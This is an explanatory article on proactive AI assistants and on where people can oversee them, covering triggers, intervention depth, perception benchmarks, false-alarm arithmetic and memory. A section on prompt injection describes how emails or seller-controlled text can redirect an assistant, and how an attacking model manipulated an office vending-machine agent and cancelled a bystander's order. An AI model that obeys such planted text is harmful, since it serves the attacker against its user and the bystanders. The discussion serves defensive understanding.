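# Human oversight of proactive AI assistants in shared physical and virtual spaces

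## What a proactive assistant is and where people can oversee it

A proactive AI assistant is an AI system that starts work nobody explicitly requested, to meet a need it has inferred. It uses information from an inbox, a screen or a room to infer that somebody could use help, then prepares, proposes or carries out an action. Its user is the person it acts for, who can set its limits. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do et al., 2026) defines proactivity in nearly the same way, as an agent anticipating a user's needs, problems or opportunities and trying to address them without being asked.

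An assistant is proactive when it acts without a request. One that works overnight on a spreadsheet its user asked for is persistent but still reactive, and so is one that delivers a reminder the user set last week. Companies tend to sell persistence and proactivity together as an "always-on" agent, which makes them harder to tell apart.

In an invented example, Ana shares a flat with Ben. Her assistant reads her email and calendar, sees the kitchen through a camera, can order groceries and directs a small household robot. Ana is the user. Ben is a bystander, someone the assistant observes or affects who is not its user. The camera films him and the robot moves his things, though he didn't set up the assistant. Their flat is a shared environment, a place where the assistant's actions affect people besides its user. Group chats and code repositories are shared environments too.

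Suppose Ana has friends coming on Friday. With a reactive assistant, she types on Thursday evening that she needs the ingredients for a lasagne for six. The assistant fills a basket, she checks it, and the order goes out. A proactive assistant finds an email on Thursday morning in which the last guest accepts, sees a calendar entry that reads "lasagne, 8 pm", and detects that there is no milk in the fridge. It then fills the basket before Ana has thought about shopping.

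That saves her the trouble of noticing. But the assistant has to guess everything it would have learned from her request, including whether she still plans to cook, whether the number is still six, and whether anyone else is doing the shopping. If Ben bought everything on his way home, the basket is a false alarm, an intervention when no help was needed or wanted. The opposite error is a missed need, when help was needed and the assistant did nothing.

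### From LookOut to Duet

The idea of a proactive assistant is older than language models. *Personal Agents*, an online guide by AI Engineer, traces it to Calendar Apprentice, a program that Tom Mitchell and colleagues described in 1994. The program suggested values for the fields of an appointment and learned from users' corrections. When a user cut a proposed 60-minute meeting to 30 minutes, the change became a training example. The evidence was limited by later standards, covering about five user-years of experience among a handful of people.

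*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Eric Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, an add-on to Microsoft's Outlook email program. "Mixed-initiative" means that either the person or the software can start a contribution. Whenever the user opened a message, LookOut estimated from its text how likely the user was to want the calendar. Its classifier had learned from about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. LookOut then did nothing, asked the user, or filled in an appointment for the user to edit, depending on that probability and on how much each option was expected to help or hinder the user. If it could not work out the day, it opened the whole week and left the rest to the user. In one mode, an animated character asked the question aloud, and if the user didn't answer, it made an apologetic gesture and disappeared.

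Several of Horvitz's twelve principles concern oversight, though he did not use the word. Users should be able to start and end the service easily, wrong guesses should cause little trouble, and when a guess is uncertain, the software should do less and do it correctly. Far more people encountered unrequested help through Clippy, the animated paper clip that Microsoft put into Office 97. It offered help when a document began to look like a letter. Many users found it a nuisance, and Microsoft turned it off by default in 2001.

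LookOut worked on the message its user was reading, so the user could see each guess and correct it immediately. Later systems depended less on what the user was doing at that moment. Platformer's *ChatGPT develops a Pulse* describes a feature that OpenAI tested in September 2025, which showed users items they hadn't requested, such as a guide to Heathrow airport before a trip. Pulse produced things to read, while the products of autumn 2026 can also send messages, buy things and make bookings, and they keep working when the user's phone is off.

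Meta came first with Muse, which it launched in the United States on 8 September, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、能動型AIエージェント「Claude Duet」発表 Meta「Muse」と競合* (2026). Muse runs on its own virtual machine in the cloud, and people talk to it in an app or through WhatsApp. It is free for most uses, and Meta says it offers unprompted help, such as turning a recipe video that someone saved on Instagram into a grocery list. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s Dots explained* cites an estimate from the market-research firm Sensor Tower of about 2.8 million downloads in two weeks. A month later, Mark Zuckerberg claimed over 10 million users, according to a Fortune headline that ran beside Shao (2026), *Anthropic joins Meta and OpenAI’s personal AI assistant race with Duet*.

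OpenAI followed on 29 September with *Introducing dots*. A dot is an agent inside ChatGPT with its own cloud computer and browser. At launch, only subscribers to the more expensive plans in selected markets could use one. On 2 December OpenAI opened dots to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide, extended them to the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland, and switched them on by default for Enterprise customers. In one of OpenAI's examples, the price of a television drops by $300 a few weeks after the user bought it. The dot notices the drop, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves.

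Duet is the least widely available. Anthropic opened a research preview on 21 October, by waitlist, to US subscribers on the Pro and Max plans (*Introducing Claude Duet*, 2026). Duet sends a brief each morning and messages the user during the day when something in their apps seems to need attention. Anthropic acknowledges that Duet can misjudge urgency and does less well at personal errands such as booking tickets, according to CNA's *Anthropic unveils Claude Duet AI agent app*. As of 3 December, neither Duet nor Muse had reached consumers in Europe (Faisal, *OpenAI Takes Dots to ChatGPT Plus Users Worldwide*, 2026).

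OpenClaw is an open-source framework with no waitlist. Oh and colleagues name it among the tools that let anyone run a personal agent on their own device. Shipper (2026), in *Vibe Check*, puts dots in the same class as OpenClaw and Muse. Being open source makes a considerable difference to oversight, because whoever installs an open-source agent can also change or remove its safeguards.

All of these serve one person at a time. Anthropic's Claude Tag works in a shared environment from the start, in public channels of the office chat program Slack. According to Fortune (2026), an "ambient" setting lets it post updates and follow up on forgotten threads in view of everyone in the channel.

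### The working loop

Oh and colleagues describe each step of a proactive agent's work as three operations. All three use the context $c_t$, which is the information available to the assistant at step $t$, such as new emails, the calendar, the camera image, and whatever it has kept from earlier sessions. The first operation, $z_t = \mathcal{R}(c_t)$, condenses the context into $z_t$, a summary of the situation. For Ana, the summary would include her likely goals, whether she is busy, what is in the fridge, and when the food is needed. The policy $\pi_A$ then uses the summary and the full context to select an action, $a_t \sim \pi_A(\cdot \mid z_t, c_t)$. The sign $\sim$ means that the action is drawn from a range of possible ones, so the assistant may act differently in identical situations. Finally, $\mathcal{U}$ updates the context with what the assistant did and what it observed next,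 $o_{t+1}$, including Ana's reaction: $c_{t+1} = \mathcal{U}(c_t, a_t, o_{t+1})$.

The actions available to a proactive assistant include doing nothing and postponing the work. Doing nothing is therefore an output of the system, and it can be wrong like any other output.

Oh and colleagues want $\mathcal{R}$ to keep observed facts apart from inferred states. For example, the assistant knows that Ana has allowed it to order staples, but it only infers from her full calendar that she is too busy to shop today. If it records that inference as a fact and the inference is wrong, even a perfect decision rule will choose an action for the wrong situation. The error can also persist. If Ana is in a hurry and accepts a basket she did not need, the update step can take this as a sign that she likes having the shopping done for her.

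The memory store holds the information about people, routines and past work that the assistant keeps between sessions. AI Engineer recommends separating three kinds of content in it: what the assistant understands about the person, what work is unfinished, and what the assistant has authority to do. An assistant may know that someone prefers afternoon meetings without knowing whether a meeting is still necessary, and knowing both would not authorize it to send the invitation.

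People can intervene in this loop because the language model acts only through a harness, the software that supplies its tools, memory and permissions. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) describes every such system as $S = (M, H, E, U)$, for model, harness, environment, and the user or institution that delegates authority. The model proposes an action, the harness allows or blocks it, and allowed actions change the environment. A spending limit in the harness holds even when the model has misjudged the state of the kitchen. Zhu and Cai also insist on checking success against the state of the world, because the model's own report of success is weak evidence. In Ana's case, that means checking what the shop delivered.

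### Triggers and intervention depth

A trigger is an event that starts the assistant looking for work, and Oh and colleagues distinguish three kinds. The first is a user's ongoing request. For example, Ana asks the assistant to put Friday's dinner in the calendar, and while doing so it also checks the fridge, although she didn't ask about groceries. The second is an outside event. Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s Dots are always-on agents* (2026) describes a dot that begins to investigate a software bug as soon as somebody mentions it in Slack. The third is the assistant's own periodic review, which Duet runs every few hours, according to Business Today's *An AI assistant that works without being asked*.

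The trigger makes a big difference to who is around when something goes wrong. After making a request, Ana still has the phone in her hand. When an event is the trigger, anyone who can cause that event can start the assistant, including a stranger who sends an email. This allows prompt injection, in which the assistant reads text or images and mistakes them for instructions. A periodic review runs whether or not anyone is paying attention, and it is slow. If reviews are several hours apart, milk that runs out at ten may go unnoticed until the afternoon. A review also uses resources even when it finds nothing. Mynavi News points out that Duet's background checks use up part of the subscriber's allowance.

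How far the assistant then goes alone is its intervention depth. Oh and colleagues adapt their scale from earlier work on shared control:

- Prepare: the assistant gathers or organises material but neither shows it nor changes anything. The basket for Friday exists, and Ana does not know about it yet.
- Suggest: it presents the work for review. Ana gets a message with the basket and can order, edit or ignore it.
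- Execute: it acts without further confirmation. The groceries arrive.

These levels mark the point at which a person comes in, so they are a poor measure of how much work the machine does. Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents* retells OpenAI's story of a tester who forgot to bill a publication for an article. The dot detected the omission, wrote the invoice, and sent it after the tester approved. This scale counts that as only a suggestion, although the dot did nearly all the work.

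One assistant can have different degrees of autonomy on different tasks. In an example by Oh and colleagues, a software developer lets the agent edit test code freely but wants to review every change to the application itself. If she starts wanting to review the test code too after a run of mistakes, that is evidence that she trusts the agent less.

Preparation on a screen is mostly harmless, but the assistant must read private material to do it, and AI Engineer observes that a draft saved in someone's Gmail account is already a stored object in that mailbox. In a room, preparation is hard to distinguish from action. If a robot fetches the lasagne dish and sets it on the counter, Ana would call that preparation, but Ben, who wanted to use the counter, would call it an action.

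### Where a person can stand

People often say that such a system is safe because it has a "human in the loop". The phrase covers at least five positions, and someone in one of them may know and be able to do very little of what is possible in another. For the grocery order and the robot they look like this:

| Position | When Ana is in it | What she has to go on | How long she has |
|---|---|---|---|
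| Setting limits | Before any order exists | Kinds of action, no particular case | As long as she likes |
| Approving | When the basket is ready | One proposed action, as the assistant presents it | Until the delivery slot closes |
| Watching | While the assistant works | Steps on a screen or movements in a room, seldom the reasons | As long as the task runs |
| Interrupting | When something looks wrong | Whatever she has just noticed | Perhaps an hour for an order, seconds for a robot |
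| Reviewing afterwards | Once the food has arrived | Results and a record of the steps | As long as she likes, but too late to prevent anything |

Current products combine several of these. According to Meta, Muse asks before it sends an email and shows a record of everything it has done and plans to do. Engadget reports that a dot's user can open its computer to see what it is doing. Since December, users have also been able to view and delete a dot's running tasks.

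Intervention depth determines where a person can oversee the assistant. When the assistant executes an action, Ana by definition can't approve it first, so she has to rely on the limits she set earlier, catch the action while it runs, or correct it afterward. When the assistant prepares something, she may have nothing to judge until it shows her the result.

Nothing happens without approval, which makes it look like the strongest position for oversight, but the approver's information comes from the system she is supposed to check. Ana's screen lists milk, pasta and a price, but probably not the assumption that Ben has not been shopping, which she could easily have corrected.

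Zhu and Cai also distinguish between whoever delegates the authority, the operator who approves, monitors or takes over on that person's behalf, and the people affected by the consequences. Ana fills the first two roles herself. In a company, a manager may set the agent up and an employee may click "approve", perhaps without knowing what the manager intended. Zhu and Cai warn against treating an available takeover button as proof of effective control. If the stop button is on Ana's phone and she is in a meeting, it doesn't help when a robot is carrying a hot dish towards Ben. Ben has the best view of the robot, but he has no stop button unless somebody has given him one.

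When the assistant misses a need, people overseeing it from almost any position in the table won't notice. There is no shopping basket to approve or movement to interrupt, and a record of actions won't show the missed need unless the assistant also logs the times it considered helping and did nothing. People usually find out for themselves, for example when they open the fridge and something is missing.

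## Perception: noticing that someone may need help

An assistant can only offer Ana groceries if something in its input suggests she may need them. Some of that input arrives in separate pieces, such as emails, calendar changes and phone notifications, which the assistant can examine one by one as they come in. Much of what current products promise to notice arrives this way. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* mentions an unexpected increase in an internet bill and a scheduling conflict at a volunteer event. Rhein-Zeitung's *Assistent im Hintergrund* (2026) explains that users can give a dot access to their mail and calendar. The assistant then mainly has to connect one written entry with another.

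Screens, cameras and microphones produce a continuous stream (which, in Ana's kitchen, includes Ben), so a developer must choose how often the assistant looks. One screenshot or video frame per second is a common choice in research. Speech usually passes through a recogniser first, and this adds a delay, because a sentence only becomes text after the speaker has finished it. At each look, a model receives the newest sample plus a stretch of the recent past, and outputs either "respond" or "stay silent". Tang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *ProAgentBench*, write this judgement as

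$$B_t = f(U, O_{1:t}) \in \{0, 1\}$$

where $O_{1:t}$ is everything the assistant has observed up to time $t$, $U$ is what it knows about the user, and $B_t$ is 1 if the user needs help now. The subscript $1{:}t$ contains most of the difficulty. Someone who watches a recording to the end sees the pot boil over and knows that a warning was due ten seconds earlier. The assistant had to choose at that earlier time, with only some foam to go on.

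### Scene, aim and moment

Suppose the assistant tells Ana on Thursday evening that she needs milk for the lasagne. It may have misread the scene, because there is milk in the fridge door, where the camera can't see it. Or it may be right about the milk but have misread her aim, because she has decided to take her friends to a restaurant. It can also be right about both and get the timing wrong, for example by sending the message ten minutes after she has left the shop.

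These errors need different remedies. A second camera would show the milk, but no camera would reveal the restaurant plan, which the assistant could learn about by briefly asking Ana. The late message is hard to recognize as an error in a later review because everything in it was true. Tests of proactive assistants often combine the three errors into a single score, so it helps to check what each test counted as a mistake.

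### Guessing aims from a screen

Tang and colleagues recorded more than 500 hours of ordinary computer work, mostly by students, and divided it into 28,528 events. In 7,222 of these, about a quarter, the user asked a chatbot for help, and the researchers treated those moments as the true cases of need. A model then had to predict from the preceding five minutes whether the user would ask for help at that point, and what they would ask.

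Precision and recall measure the two ways to fail at the first task. Precision is the share of interventions that were warranted, so it falls with every false alarm. Recall is the share of needs that the assistant found, so it falls with every missed need. The F1 score combines them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

$TP$ counts the correct interventions, $FP$ the false alarms and $FN$ the missed needs. F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high, and a low F1 can result from low precision, low recall or both.

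Most of the models intervened too readily. DeepSeek-V3.2 was the most accurate without extra training, at 64.4%, with a recall of 81.1% and a precision of 60.8%. These figures imply that the user needed help in about half of the test moments, and that the model raised a false alarm in roughly 52% of the others. The false-alarm rate would be lower over a whole day, because the researchers left out idle time and deliberately chose negative examples that resembled moments of need. Asking the models to reason step by step had inconsistent effects, raising GPT-4o-mini's recall to 99.5% but lowering that of the small Qwen3-VL-8B to 17.1%. Tang and colleagues observed that the reasoning tended to drift towards problems the user might have later.

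The models did worse at identifying what the user wanted. They named the right broad category of request, such as looking something up or writing code, in only about 28% to 38% of cases. An assistant can therefore correctly detect that a student is stuck but still prepare the wrong help most of the time.

Training Llama-3.1-8B on 741 recorded examples of real behaviour raised its accuracy from 57.3% to 74.0%, while the same number of examples invented by a language model raised it only to 62.1%. One likely reason is that language models do not reproduce the timing of real requests. People asked for help in bursts, with several queries close together and then a long gap. When a language model picked, from the same points in time, those at which a user would ask, its choices were spaced far more evenly.

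Newer models would probably score higher on all of this, since the ones tested were small or already old by late 2026. The labels are a more lasting problem because they are based on whether a student opened a chatbot. A student who struggled for ten minutes without opening one is labeled as not needing help, and a student who did open one may still have disliked being interrupted a minute earlier.

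### ProAgent: one model for when, another for what

An assistant in a room can't wait for somebody to open an application. *Proactive Physical AI through Continuous Observation and Timely Intervention* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes ProAgent, a system that watches video and directs speech or devices. One model decides several times a second whether to respond, and another handles the slower work of composing a reply or moving a robot. A single model doing both would stop watching while it carried out a response.

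The Timing Model, which has about 4 billion parameters, receives a new observation every 200 milliseconds and makes about 4.7 decisions a second, each either "silence" or "response". The Response Model is several times larger and follows the same stream. When the Timing Model triggers it, the Response Model determines whom to address, what to say, or which device function to call. Observation continues while a response is in progress, but further triggers do not queue new requests.

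Internet video is plentiful but isn't labeled with when an assistant should have spoken, so Yang and colleagues built an automated pipeline to add those labels. It started with 20,258 videos of activities such as cooking and assembly, along with recordings of unusual events, many of which already had descriptions. With the whole video available, the pipeline located an event, searched for earlier signs of it, and marked the window in which a response would have been useful. It then cut the videos into sequences of up to 17 frames, usually one per second. At each frame, the Timing Model had access only to what had happened so far and had to produce the right label. The pipeline produced 224,268 sequences containing about 2.06 million decisions.

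The pipeline discarded periods when it was unclear whether help was due, which probably removed many of the hardest cases. Of the remaining decisions, 47% were "response", a far higher share than would occur in any kitchen in a normal week.

In the main test, the researchers ran each of 200 videos under two conditions. In the explicit condition, the system received a question, such as what steps go into preparing the avocado. In the role condition, it received only the role of a cooking assistant and instructions to attend to progress, utensils and safety. A response counted as correct if it began within a marked time window, and each window could match only one response. The content of the response did not affect this score.

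ProAgent's F1 was 42.43% in the explicit condition, 6.27 percentage points above the best competing system. In the role condition it scored 33.45%, and its lead shrank to 1.47 points. The role result matters more for proactive assistance because the explicit condition includes a question that specifies what to look for.

F1 combines precision and recall, so ProAgent's score of 42.43% does not mean it was right 42% of the time. It produced only 0.04 unmatched responses per minute, or one every 25 minutes. When an assistant raises no false alarms, its recall cannot be higher than its F1, so ProAgent probably missed more than half of the marked windows. LiveStar, its closest rival in the role condition, responded too often, with 7.65 unmatched responses per minute against ProAgent's 0.18. Dispider was almost always silent and scored 1.09%.

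Some of ProAgent's lead comes from speed. The commercial models took about 15 to 20 seconds on average to produce their first words, including network time, while ProAgent took about one second. A correct remark that arrives 15 seconds late is often too late to be useful. Yang and colleagues also tested the systems on 250 questions with no real-time deadline. Each system knew what to wait for and had to respond within two seconds of the right moment in the video. Gemini 3.7 Flash succeeded on 80.0%, GPT-6 on 73.2%, and ProAgent's Timing Model on 57.2%. Large general models seem to judge the moment better than the Timing Model when they have enough time.

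Training still accounts for a good part of the result. Replacing the trained Timing Model with its untrained original, while keeping the same Response Model, lowered F1 from 42.43% to 30.49% and barely changed the speed. In the 250-question test, the trained model responded on time 143 times, early 71 times and late 10 times, and it missed 26 moments, so about two thirds of its errors were early responses.

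Constant watching takes a lot of computation, and reducing that computation can affect what the system notices. ProAgent can skip the parts of a frame that barely differ from the previous frame. At a mild setting, it kept 68% of the image data and made the same decision as full processing 98.65% of the time. At the harshest setting tested, it kept 16% and agreed 93.42% of the time. Because ProAgent compares each frame only with the previous one, it might never detect a slow change, such as a sauce gradually starting to burn at the bottom of a pan.

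The robot trials tested Reachy Mini, a small robot, in 60 cases, divided equally among guiding an activity, warning of errors or risks, and responding to people's needs. ProAgent's average timing error was between 1.26 and 1.98 seconds, depending on the category. The lowest error among competitors was close to ProAgent's for warnings, at 1.62 seconds, but was 9.03 seconds for people's needs. ProAgent also completed 85% to 91% of the required events, compared with 68% to 83% for the best competitor in each category. These results are strong, but every case contained something to respond to, so the trials can't show how often the robot would interrupt people when no response was needed.

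Yang and colleagues describe a recording in which the robot approaches a person who has sat down holding their lower leg. They note that the approach does not show that the person wanted help or recovered. In another recording, a library visitor looks around, which could mean that they are lost or browsing. Yang and colleagues recommend finding out whether help is welcome before offering directions.

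### Has the person finished this step?

Some assistants only need to notice when a user is ready for the next instruction. *Great! The Next Step Is* (Andrist, Bohus and colleagues, 2026) studies a headset assistant that guides people through physical tasks, such as making a badge or mixing a drink. In the original recordings, users had to announce that they were ready. The researchers tested whether general-purpose models could detect readiness from the recordings.

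Even with the full video, the researchers found some steps hard to judge. They could not see when the mint in a cocktail shaker was crushed enough, so they trusted the worker's decision to stop. They labelled the state of the objects rather than the worker's movements. By their strict standard, a worker who used the wrong type of shaker never reached the correct state, even if the drink was right. Someone who cared only about the drink would have labelled that state correct.

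Gemini 3.1 Pro, asked once a second about the video so far, scored best on conventional measures, answering 82.6% of the individual queries correctly. In use, however, the assistant moves on to the next instruction at the first "yes". Judged by that first "yes", Gemini moved on wrongly in 47.9% of the 1,179 steps.

Repeated querying explains much of the gap. A step took about 27 queries on average, and each query made before the worker had finished was another chance for a premature "yes". Even if each of 27 queries had only an independent 2% chance of this error, 42% of the steps would go wrong.

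The system worked better when it checked less often. The model estimates how long the step will take, and the system waits that long before asking again, which Andrist and colleagues call dynamic prompting. This reduced wrong interventions to 11.0% of steps, but it saved less time: 31.9% of what perfect timing would have saved, compared with 45.3% for the second-by-second video method. Waiting for two or three consecutive "yes" answers could also reduce false alarms, but would add some delay.

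Few combinations of model and prompt beat a simple timer rule that gave every worker exactly the time an expert had needed. That rule was wrong in 39.6% of steps and saved 35.8% of the possible time. With ten extra seconds, it was wrong in 18.7% and saved 23.6%. The study left out slower reasoning models and ignored computing delays. No worker received any of the interventions, so it is unknown how many premature instructions would have led to a ruined badge and how many would have had little effect.

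### Why rare needs produce many false alarms

All these tests contain far more moments of need than an ordinary day does. Suppose Ana's assistant examines 1,000 moments a day, and 10 of them call for help. Its recall is 80%, so it finds 8 of those 10. Its false-positive rate is 2%, so it also intervenes at about 20 of the 990 moments when nobody needs help. Only 8 of its 28 interventions, about 29%, are warranted.

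In general, if $p$ is the share of moments that call for help, $r$ the recall and $f$ the false-positive rate, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\,p}{r\,p + f\,(1-p)}$$

With $p = 0.01$, even a small $f$ outweighs a good $r$, because $f$ applies to 99 times as many moments. Overall accuracy does not reflect this. Ana's assistant judges 97.8% of moments correctly, but an assistant that never did anything would reach 99%.

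The invented assistant has an F1 of about 42%, almost the same as ProAgent's in the explicit condition, but it finds most of Ana's needs and needlessly interrupts her 20 times a day. ProAgent seldom offered help needlessly in that test, but it probably missed more than half of the needs. Anyone choosing between two assistants should therefore ask for precision and recall separately, and for the number of false alarms per day.

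Several changes would raise the share of warranted interventions, though by very different amounts:

| Change to Ana's assistant | Needs found, of 10 | False alarms per day | Share of interventions warranted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 19.8 | 29% |
| It finds every need | 10 | 19.8 | 34% |
| False-positive rate falls to 0.5% | 8 | 5.0 | 62% |
| It examines only 200 moments, which include 9 of the needs | 7.2 | 3.8 | 65% |
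| It checks the same scene twice; the second look confirms 90% of true needs and half the false alarms | 7.2 | 9.9 | 42% |
| A separate source, equally good and with independent errors, must agree | 6.4 | 0.4 | 94% |

Looking only when a need is likely, such as on the evenings before a dinner in the calendar, helps far more than better recall, which makes little difference, but the assistant then misses whatever happens at other times. The second look at the same scene is of limited use because a carton hidden behind the juice is still hidden a second later. A source that makes different errors, such as yesterday's shopping receipt, would reveal that the assistant had missed the carton. The 94% in the last row holds only if the errors are fully independent, which is rare with real sources. Andrist and colleagues suggest a similar rule, under which an assistant intervenes only when several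 signs agree, such as the state of the objects, the absence of speech and a plausible amount of elapsed time.

The count of "moments" is somewhat arbitrary, since a system that looks five times a second would have hundreds of thousands of them in a day. False alarms per hour are easier to interpret. ProAgent's 0.18 unmatched responses per minute in the role condition amount to about 11 an hour, or over 170 in a 16-hour day. This rate probably overstates the nuisance in a quiet flat, because the test videos were full of activity and the marked windows did not cover every remark that could have been useful. How sure the assistant should be before it acts on a reading depends on the consequences of a mistake, which is a matter for the decision step.

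### When somebody writes the input to mislead

An attacker can use a prompt injection to mislead the assistant deliberately, whereas a hidden milk carton misleads it by accident. OpenAI's *Prompt injections* compares the attack to phishing, in which a fraudulent email tricks a person into giving something away.

This failure belongs under perception because it occurs when the assistant reads. A stranger's email in Ana's inbox is part of the scene the assistant observes. If the assistant treats a sentence in that email as something Ana wants, it replaces her aim with the stranger's, and may then pursue that aim competently. Language models are prone to this because they receive both instructions and reading material as text. *Not an A11y* (2026), a study of agents that operate phones, argues that an agent should treat text from its surroundings as untrusted data unless the user has explicitly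 authorised it.

An assistant that reads without being asked is more exposed to attack, partly because it reads more. When Ana asks for lasagne ingredients, a sudden payment to an unknown account clearly has nothing to do with her request. A proactive assistant has no such request to compare an action with. It searches its input for things that need doing, so an email containing a task is what it is looking for. The attacker also doesn't have to guess when Ana will ask about something, because the assistant will open the message anyway. OpenAI plans to give each dot its own email address and to let dots help in meetings, which would increase the number of people whose words reach them. If the assistant also stores what it reads, false information from an email can remain in its memory after the email is gone.

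An attack can succeed without making the assistant do anything forbidden. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* that text controlled by a seller could steer a proactive assistant's advice towards the seller's product. Simulated users then accepted the product more often, by an average of 34 to 77 percentage points across three test environments.

The main defence that developers measured in 2026 was training against simulated attackers. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a model that the company trained to find prompt injections and then used to train GPT-5.6. The model succeeded in 84% of scenarios against the older GPT-5.1, while human testers succeeded in 13%. It also attacked a real vending machine run by an AI agent in OpenAI's office, where it lowered prices and cancelled the order of another customer, who had no part in the exchange and no way to notice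 it.

After the training, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. Direct injections arrive in the conversation, but the main risk to a proactive assistant is indirect injections, which arrive through emails, web pages and tools. OpenAI reports over 97% success in resisting these on several benchmarks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that, in the model's safety results, attacks succeeded more often through tools and outside content than through chat. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* reports that about 3.8% of "stronger" injections still succeed. All of these are OpenAI's own measurements, and the 0.05% figure comes from attacks by GPT-Red, which helped with the training, so a different attacker might well succeed more often.

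An attacker can keep trying, so a 3.8% failure rate that would be excellent for detecting milk is less reassuring here. If each attempt independently had a 3.8% chance of success, 18 attempts would give an even chance of at least one success, and 100 would give a 98% chance. Sending 100 emails costs almost nothing. Real attempts resemble one another, so the true odds would be somewhat lower, but a determined sender can also study what failed and change it.

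Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that prompt injection may never be completely preventable and advised security staff to concentrate on reducing its impact, Storyboard18 reported in December 2025. For Ana's assistant, that means restricting what it can buy, send or delete after it reads a message from someone she doesn't know.

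## Memory and reflection: learning a person's habits and correcting mistakes

A camera can show that Ana has put a mug on the counter, but not what she wants in it. *An Agentic Framework for Proactive Robots with Procedural Assistance Memory* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to explain why an assistant needs a memory. One person might want coffee and another hot water for tea, and the assistant can tell which only from a record of earlier mornings. Mistakes in that record also carry over into new decisions, and Ana may never see the record.

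### What goes into the memory store

Suppose Ana types "no walnuts, please, Ben is allergic" while she plans a dinner on Monday. The assistant can keep this in at least four forms:

| Form | What the memory store holds | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Raw log | The whole conversation, with its date | The sentence is hard to find among thousands of others |
| Summary | "Monday: planned a dinner, discussed ingredients" | The allergy has dropped out |
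| Profile | "Ana avoids walnuts" | The wrong person has the allergy |
| Explicit rule | "Leave walnuts out of every food order" | The rule still applies after Ben moves out |

Many systems convert one form of memory into another. OpenAI's browser Atlas, for example, can summarise the web pages someone visits and use the summaries to update a set of "browser memories". OpenAI deletes the page contents immediately and the summaries within seven days, but the user can still view the memories. These deletions limit how much private material the company holds, but they also mean nobody can later check a memory against the page it came from.

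Systems also differ in what prompts them to save a memory. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes how this changed in ChatGPT. From April 2024, ChatGPT saved memories only during a conversation and usually needed a strong cue, such as an instruction to remember a trip. In April 2025 OpenAI added "dreaming", a background process that reads past chats and composes memories from them without such an instruction, and it released a much-expanded version in 2026. The software developer Simon Willison published some of what ChatGPT had written about him by 2025, including that he "frequently cross-validates information", a judgement about his character drawn from how he asks questions.

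A language model can only use a memory that is in its context, so the assistant has to retrieve the right ones at the right time. If the memory store is small, the harness can simply include all of it. For larger stores, many developers follow *Generative Agents* (2023), in which Joon Sung Park and colleagues ranked each memory $m$ by a sum of three numbers, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

$$\text{score}(m) = \text{recency}(m) + \text{importance}(m) + \text{relevance}(m)$$

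Recency shrinks by 0.5% for every hour since the system last retrieved the memory. Before scaling, 43% remains after a week and 3% after a month. A language model rates importance from 1 to 10 when it stores the memory, and relevance measures how closely the memory's text resembles the current situation. A month after Ana mentioned the walnuts, recency contributes almost nothing. The system will retrieve the allergy only if the model rated it as important, or if "dessert for Friday" resembles a sentence about nuts. Each retrieval also resets recency, so a memory that the assistant uses every day keeps a high recency score whether or not it is still true.

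Developers have tried several ways to handle old memories. *Anticipate and Learn* (Hu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes two of the better-known ones. MemGPT moves entries between a small working memory and a large archive, much as an operating system does, and MemoryBank writes daily summaries and lets memories fade along a curve modelled on human forgetting. Dreaming revises entries as time passes. In OpenAI's example, "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" after the trip. This update is fairly easy because the entry contains the date on which it expires, but an entry about a habit has no such date.

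### Reflection, and where the feedback comes from

Reflection is a step in which the assistant reviews its past actions and people's reactions, then rewrites its memory or rules. Park and colleagues used an early version in a simulated town of 25 characters, each run by a language model. Two or three times per simulated day, the model processed a character's 100 most recent memories, generated three broad questions about them, retrieved memories relevant to each question, and drew general conclusions. It stored these conclusions in memory with links to the memories that supported them. In Ana's flat, three purchases of oat milk might become "Ana prefers oat milk". Later reflections can build on that conclusion, so if the oat milk was for a guest, the mistake can spread to them.

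*Reflexion*, published by Noah Shinn and colleagues in the same year, applied the idea to failed tasks. After a failure, the agent wrote a short note about what had gone wrong and read it before its next attempt. With this method, the agent solved 130 of 134 household tasks in a text-based game within 12 rounds. The notes did not help much on a simulated shopping site, and the researchers stopped after four rounds.

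The game reliably signalled when Reflexion's agent had failed. Jie Huang and colleagues tested GPT-4 without such a signal in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023). When it reviewed its own answers to school mathematics problems, its accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and to 89.0% after a second. When the researchers used the correct answers to decide which responses to revise, accuracy rose to 97.5%.

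GPT-4 is an old model, and developers have since trained models to check their work as they go, which helps a good deal in mathematics and code. A model that reasons better can find an error in a sum by checking the sum itself, but it can't discover by reasoning alone that it is wrong to believe Ana likes having her dishes put away. That correction has to come from Ana, and she may give very little feedback. If she ignores a message, she may be busy, annoyed, or content.

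### A robot that rewrites its rules every night

Lee and colleagues at KAIST, a South Korean university, combined memory and reflection in a robot arm that helps someone at a desk. Once a second, one model, Qwen3.5-27B, selects either a task or no action. It receives five video frames covering the last eight seconds, the memory as text, and a fixed instruction to help before the user asks. A second model, π0.5, moves the arm.

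The memory, called Procedural Assistance Memory, is structured as a finite-state machine, which describes an activity as a set of phases and the events that lead from one phase to another. The breakfast memory has phases for preparing the meal, eating, working on a laptop, and leaving, with a cleaning break in between. Picking up a spoon, for example, marks the change from preparing to eating.

Each phase has its own assistance rules, which pair a visible cue with a task. For example, when the person pours cereal during preparation, the robot should bring the milk. Because the rules are grouped by phase, the same cue can lead to different tasks. If the robot sees an empty bowl on the desk, it should bring cereal before the meal but clear up afterward.

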